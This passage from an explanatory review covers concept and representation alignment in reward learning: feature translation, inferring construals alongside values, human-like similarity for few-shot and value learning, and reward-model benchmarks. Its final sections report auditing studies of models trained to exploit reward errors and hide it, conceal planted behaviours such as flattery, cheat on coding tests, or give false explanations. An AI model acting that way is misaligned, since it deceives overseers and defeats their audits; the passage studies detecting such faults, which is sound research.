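
| Robot's features | Translation error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Clearance plus steadiness" and steadiness | 0 | −0.2 |
| Clearance, steadiness and distance from an apple | 0 | −0.3 |
| Clearance only | 1.5 | −1.6 |

The first robot scores as well as the person's own features would, although its mixed feature would mislead anyone who read its weights. Bobu and colleagues leave interpretability out of the formula because a robot with a good translation could use that translation to explain itself. If λ were above 1.5, the robot with only clearance would score higher than the first robot, even though it could never learn to keep the cup steady.

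No kind of representation does well on all four criteria. Raw sensor readings contain all the information the robot has, but finding the relevant part takes a huge amount of data. Written features are short and readable but often incomplete. Neural networks can learn short lists that contain the wrong information. Graphs of objects and their relations are readable too, but people have to build them, and the number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of objects.

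Bobu and colleagues found only a few measurements, which are consistent with this. In the FERL experiments, for example, features that people had taught led to more accurate rewards than raw readings did, but not when the features were noisy.

### Alice and the bakery

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a learner has to get a person's concepts right before it can infer their values. People plan with a simplified picture of a situation, called a construal, which may leave out options they haven't noticed, but standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people know what every action leads to.

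In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

The proposed remedy is to infer the reward R and the construal T̃ together from the observed behaviour ζ:

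P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice picks the place she prefers 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. Before watching her, two observers give even odds on which place she prefers. The second also gives even odds on whether she knows about unlocked buildings. They watch two trips where the bakery is in the courtyard, then one where it is on an open street. The table shows each observer's probability that she prefers the bakery.

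| Trips so far | Assumes she knows | Allows that she may not |
|---|---|---|
| One to the restaurant | 5% | 35% |
| Two to the restaurant | 0.3% | 35% |
| Then one to the bakery, on an open street | 5% | 91% |

The first observer has to treat the bakery trip as a slip. The second can take it as evidence that Alice didn't know about the buildings, which explains the other two trips.

Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated people in mazes, only some of whom noticed shortcuts through the walls. When a person overlooked the shortcuts and could reach their preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference and the joint method inferred the right one. When the person knew about the shortcuts, the two methods did equally well.

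The researchers also showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% inferred the right preference, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% did. People's answers correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but these correlations are weak evidence about how people reason because they come from only four cases.

They also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

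gap ≤ D × γR_max / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward available in one step, and γ sets how much the next step counts compared with the present one. D measures how far the real outcomes of an action can differ from the imagined ones, from 0 for no difference to 2 for no overlap. At γ = 0.9, overlooking a shortcut completely (D = 2) gives a limit of 180 × R_max on the gap. But total reward can only range from −10 × R_max to 10 × R_max, so the gap cannot exceed 20 × R_max. The limit is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.22.

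The maze experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The successful observer knew about the shortcuts, so its picture of the maze differed from the person's. It only had to consider that the person might have a different picture. It could do this because the researchers had told it which detail people might overlook. The researchers acknowledge that real situations have countless such details.

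A learner and a person can use the same word for different features. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, but the pointing can't settle whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". The paper also mentions an image classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background. A language model that scores responses for honesty could likewise be scoring some other quality.

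### When matching behaviour is enough

If we only want to buy Alice's usual coffee, we can copy her choices without knowing why she makes them. Copying fails when someone tells her about the unlocked building, because she then goes to the bakery.

Two learners that use different features but assign the same reward to every option will generally make the same choices, even in new situations. But feedback can confirm that a learner's reward matches a person's only in situations like those people have judged. In the Reacher task, for example, the learned reward predicted new comparisons well but still led the arm to miss its target.

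*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that even an accurate reward function loses information, because it reduces a hierarchy of values to a single number. For example, Alice may want coffee only because it keeps her awake on night shifts. A reward function could represent this with a feature for whether she is working, so using a single number isn't always the problem. But a learner that knew why she wants coffee could predict what she wants on her day off without having to observe her then.

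### Varying the match

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether networks with human-like features learn faster from a few examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat or a car?" The learner has its own idea of similarity, so a fraction ε of the answers are wrong from its point of view. The number of answers it needs is then proportional to

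1 / (1 − H(ε))

where H is entropy in bits. Compared with a perfect match, a learner needs 1.9 times as many answers at ε = 0.1 and 8.4 times as many at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. Above that, learning gets easier again, because a learner that knows most answers are reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with moderate alignment worst.

One study compared 491 image-recognition networks with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The networks with the most human-like features learned new categories best from a few examples, and those whose features were moderately human-like did worst. The table shows the same pattern for accuracy on unusual images, averaged over five networks in each group.

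| Images | Most human-like | Middle | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Some of these differences reflect how good the networks are overall. Networks with alignment far above or below the average still did better on these images after controlling for ordinary accuracy, but the correlations with squared distance from the average were only about 0.15 to 0.24. The theory may not explain why networks with middling alignment did worse. It predicts that a learner that reverses people's judgements will do well, but a network that is merely unlike people would agree with them about half the time. All the networks of one design, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples, so the U-shape may partly reflect which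 designs were in the sample.

#### Learning values from similar actions

Learning values is very different from recognising objects. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. One group of people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty, and another group rated how similar the actions were.

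A simple learning agent then chose among 25 of the actions 1,000 times, receiving a noisy version of the average human rating after each choice. It estimated an action's value from the ratings of similar actions, using fixed similarity scores from a language model. Finally, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

Agents with more human-like similarity scores generally chose better. For the new actions, the correlation between this alignment and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. It was −0.24 for how difficult an action is, which the researchers attributed to people differing in what they find hard. The similarities between taught and untaught actions mattered most. For morality, alignment on these pairs correlated with performance at 0.77, compared with 0.50 for alignment on the taught actions alone. A developer who checks a learner's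 features only on its training examples could therefore miss mismatches in how it relates those examples to new cases.

Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarity scores in simulations. The agents' performance fell steadily as the corruption increased, with no recovery like the one in the U-shape. This makes sense because the agents couldn't learn to reverse a misleading similarity. Below a certain level of alignment, the agents did worse than a standard method that treats every action as unrelated to the others.

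The researchers also tried description length as a deliberately poor measure of similarity. While learning about morality, agents using this measure chose actions rated below 50 about 594 times out of 1,000, compared with 38 times for agents using human similarity scores. When the reward was the length of the text, the length measure worked better than human similarity scores during learning. Human-like features are therefore useful for learning human values, but not for every task.

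However, people may have judged two actions as similar partly because both seemed wrong. If so, the human similarity scores had an advantage because they already contained some of the answers.

Wynn and colleagues also put the ratings in nine chatbots' prompts and asked the chatbots to choose. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between alignment and average rating was only 0.1. Either the chatbots had already learned what people consider immoral, or the task was too easy to show a difference.

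### What black-box reward models start with

Black-box reward models are the main evidence that a learner does not need named features. The next table lists published RewardBench 2 scores for models described in earlier sections. Guessing would score 25%.

| Reward model | What the score is built from | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 named ratings | 66.5% |
| Skywork's model, in the SARM comparison | Black box | 71.8% |
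| SARM | Discovered features | 73.6% |
| 8B model trained on 26 million comparisons | Black box | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-8B judge with learned rubrics | Written criteria | 80.9% |
| Two models in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Black box | 83.0% and 87.0% |

Black-box models have the highest scores, but the models compared differ in size, age and training data, so the ranking is weak evidence about which design is better. On RubricBench, the judge with learned rubrics beat a smaller black-box model. Neither design has a clear lead, and a model can evidently predict well without anyone naming the features.

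Reward models can do well on the same benchmark without agreeing about values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten of the best open reward models on the original RewardBench to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions about values. Models with similar training differed considerably in which tokens they scored highest.

#### Features from pretraining

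Black-box models may succeed because they start from pretrained language models instead of learning features from scratch. Those language models were trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may already represent most of what people care about. The strong results of random directions in the SparseRM tests fit this explanation.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites related evidence that pretrained models already have many of the abilities that appear after further training. Given enough attempts at each problem, they can solve as many problems as models that have had that training. But this evidence concerns abilities rather than values.

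The similarity scores that Wynn and colleagues collected allow a more direct comparison. This table shows how well several models' scores correlated with people's.

| Model | Correlation with human similarity judgements |
|---|---|
| Doc2Vec, an older way of turning text into numbers | 0.06 |
| A pretrained model for matching questions to answers | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.31 |
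| GPT-4 | 0.40 |

Pretraining can produce much more human-like features than older methods, but it doesn't guarantee them, as the second row shows. Even the best match was far from perfect, and mixing human similarity scores into each model's own improved its performance. In the robot experiments with RAPL, a network pretrained on photographs was nearly useless until its features were adjusted using people's rankings.

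Pretraining also passes on unintended preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models on two dimensions from psychology, agency (such as achievement and independence) and communion (such as warmth and connection). Reward models built on Llama favoured agency, while those built on Gemma favoured communion. The difference remained when both had the same preference data and training method, and the paper traced it to the pretrained models. Human text may supply human-like features, but a developer's choice of base model also determines how a reward model initially weighs them.

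### Does access to features help an overseer find a fault?

If a black-box reward can be accurate, the remaining reason to match a person's features is that people could use them to find mistakes. Researchers test this with audits, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask someone who doesn't know about it to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered this, while a fourth that could only send it messages did not. This comparison can't separate the benefit of looking inside the model from that of reading its training data.

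Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools one at a time in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess them. An AI investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. In the easiest group of models, tools that used the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but with the harder models they lowered it by almost four points.

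There were exceptions. One model in the easiest group was biased against AI regulation. Chat alone found the bias in 1 of 16 runs and a sparse autoencoder found it in 8, but two tools that only varied the prompts found it in 15. Displaying the right feature also doesn't help if the overseer can't guess what fault it indicates. In another case, a model cheated by writing code to fit the tests, and the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems. The investigator saw them but still asked general questions about coding.

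#### When the model explains itself

An auditor might not need internal features if a model explains itself honestly. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten named fields. Some models learned to explain the real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule. A language model then saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and tried to predict the rest.

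| Extra information | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Gradient methods, which estimate how much each field influences the decision, helped by about four to six points whether or not the model was honest. Asking the model for its reason helped most when the model was honest and hurt when it wasn't. Sparse autoencoder features didn't help in any condition, and Zhong and colleagues found that these features were no better than chance at identifying which fields the rule used.

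The gradient methods had an important advantage because they only had to identify which of ten named fields mattered. The researchers had already divided the input into those fields. With a chatbot's response, someone would first have to decide what the fields are.

#### Are the test models realistic?

These results also depend on how researchers train the faults into the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this training can damage a model in other ways. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method that kept the hidden rules but restored much of the models' general ability. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose ability recovered most. Its poor results in earlier audits may therefore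 partly reflect damaged models. Wang and colleagues didn't find an equally clear link for the other tools, so their work doesn't show that damage explains the poor results of sparse autoencoders.

In all these audits, researchers extracted the features after training. A reward model made of named concepts would give an overseer a different kind of access, closer to what the decision tree gave the people who found the Pong agents' fault. But those people had designed the agents and knew the game well, so we can't infer from the Pong result how well an outsider could use a reward model's scores for honesty and clarity.
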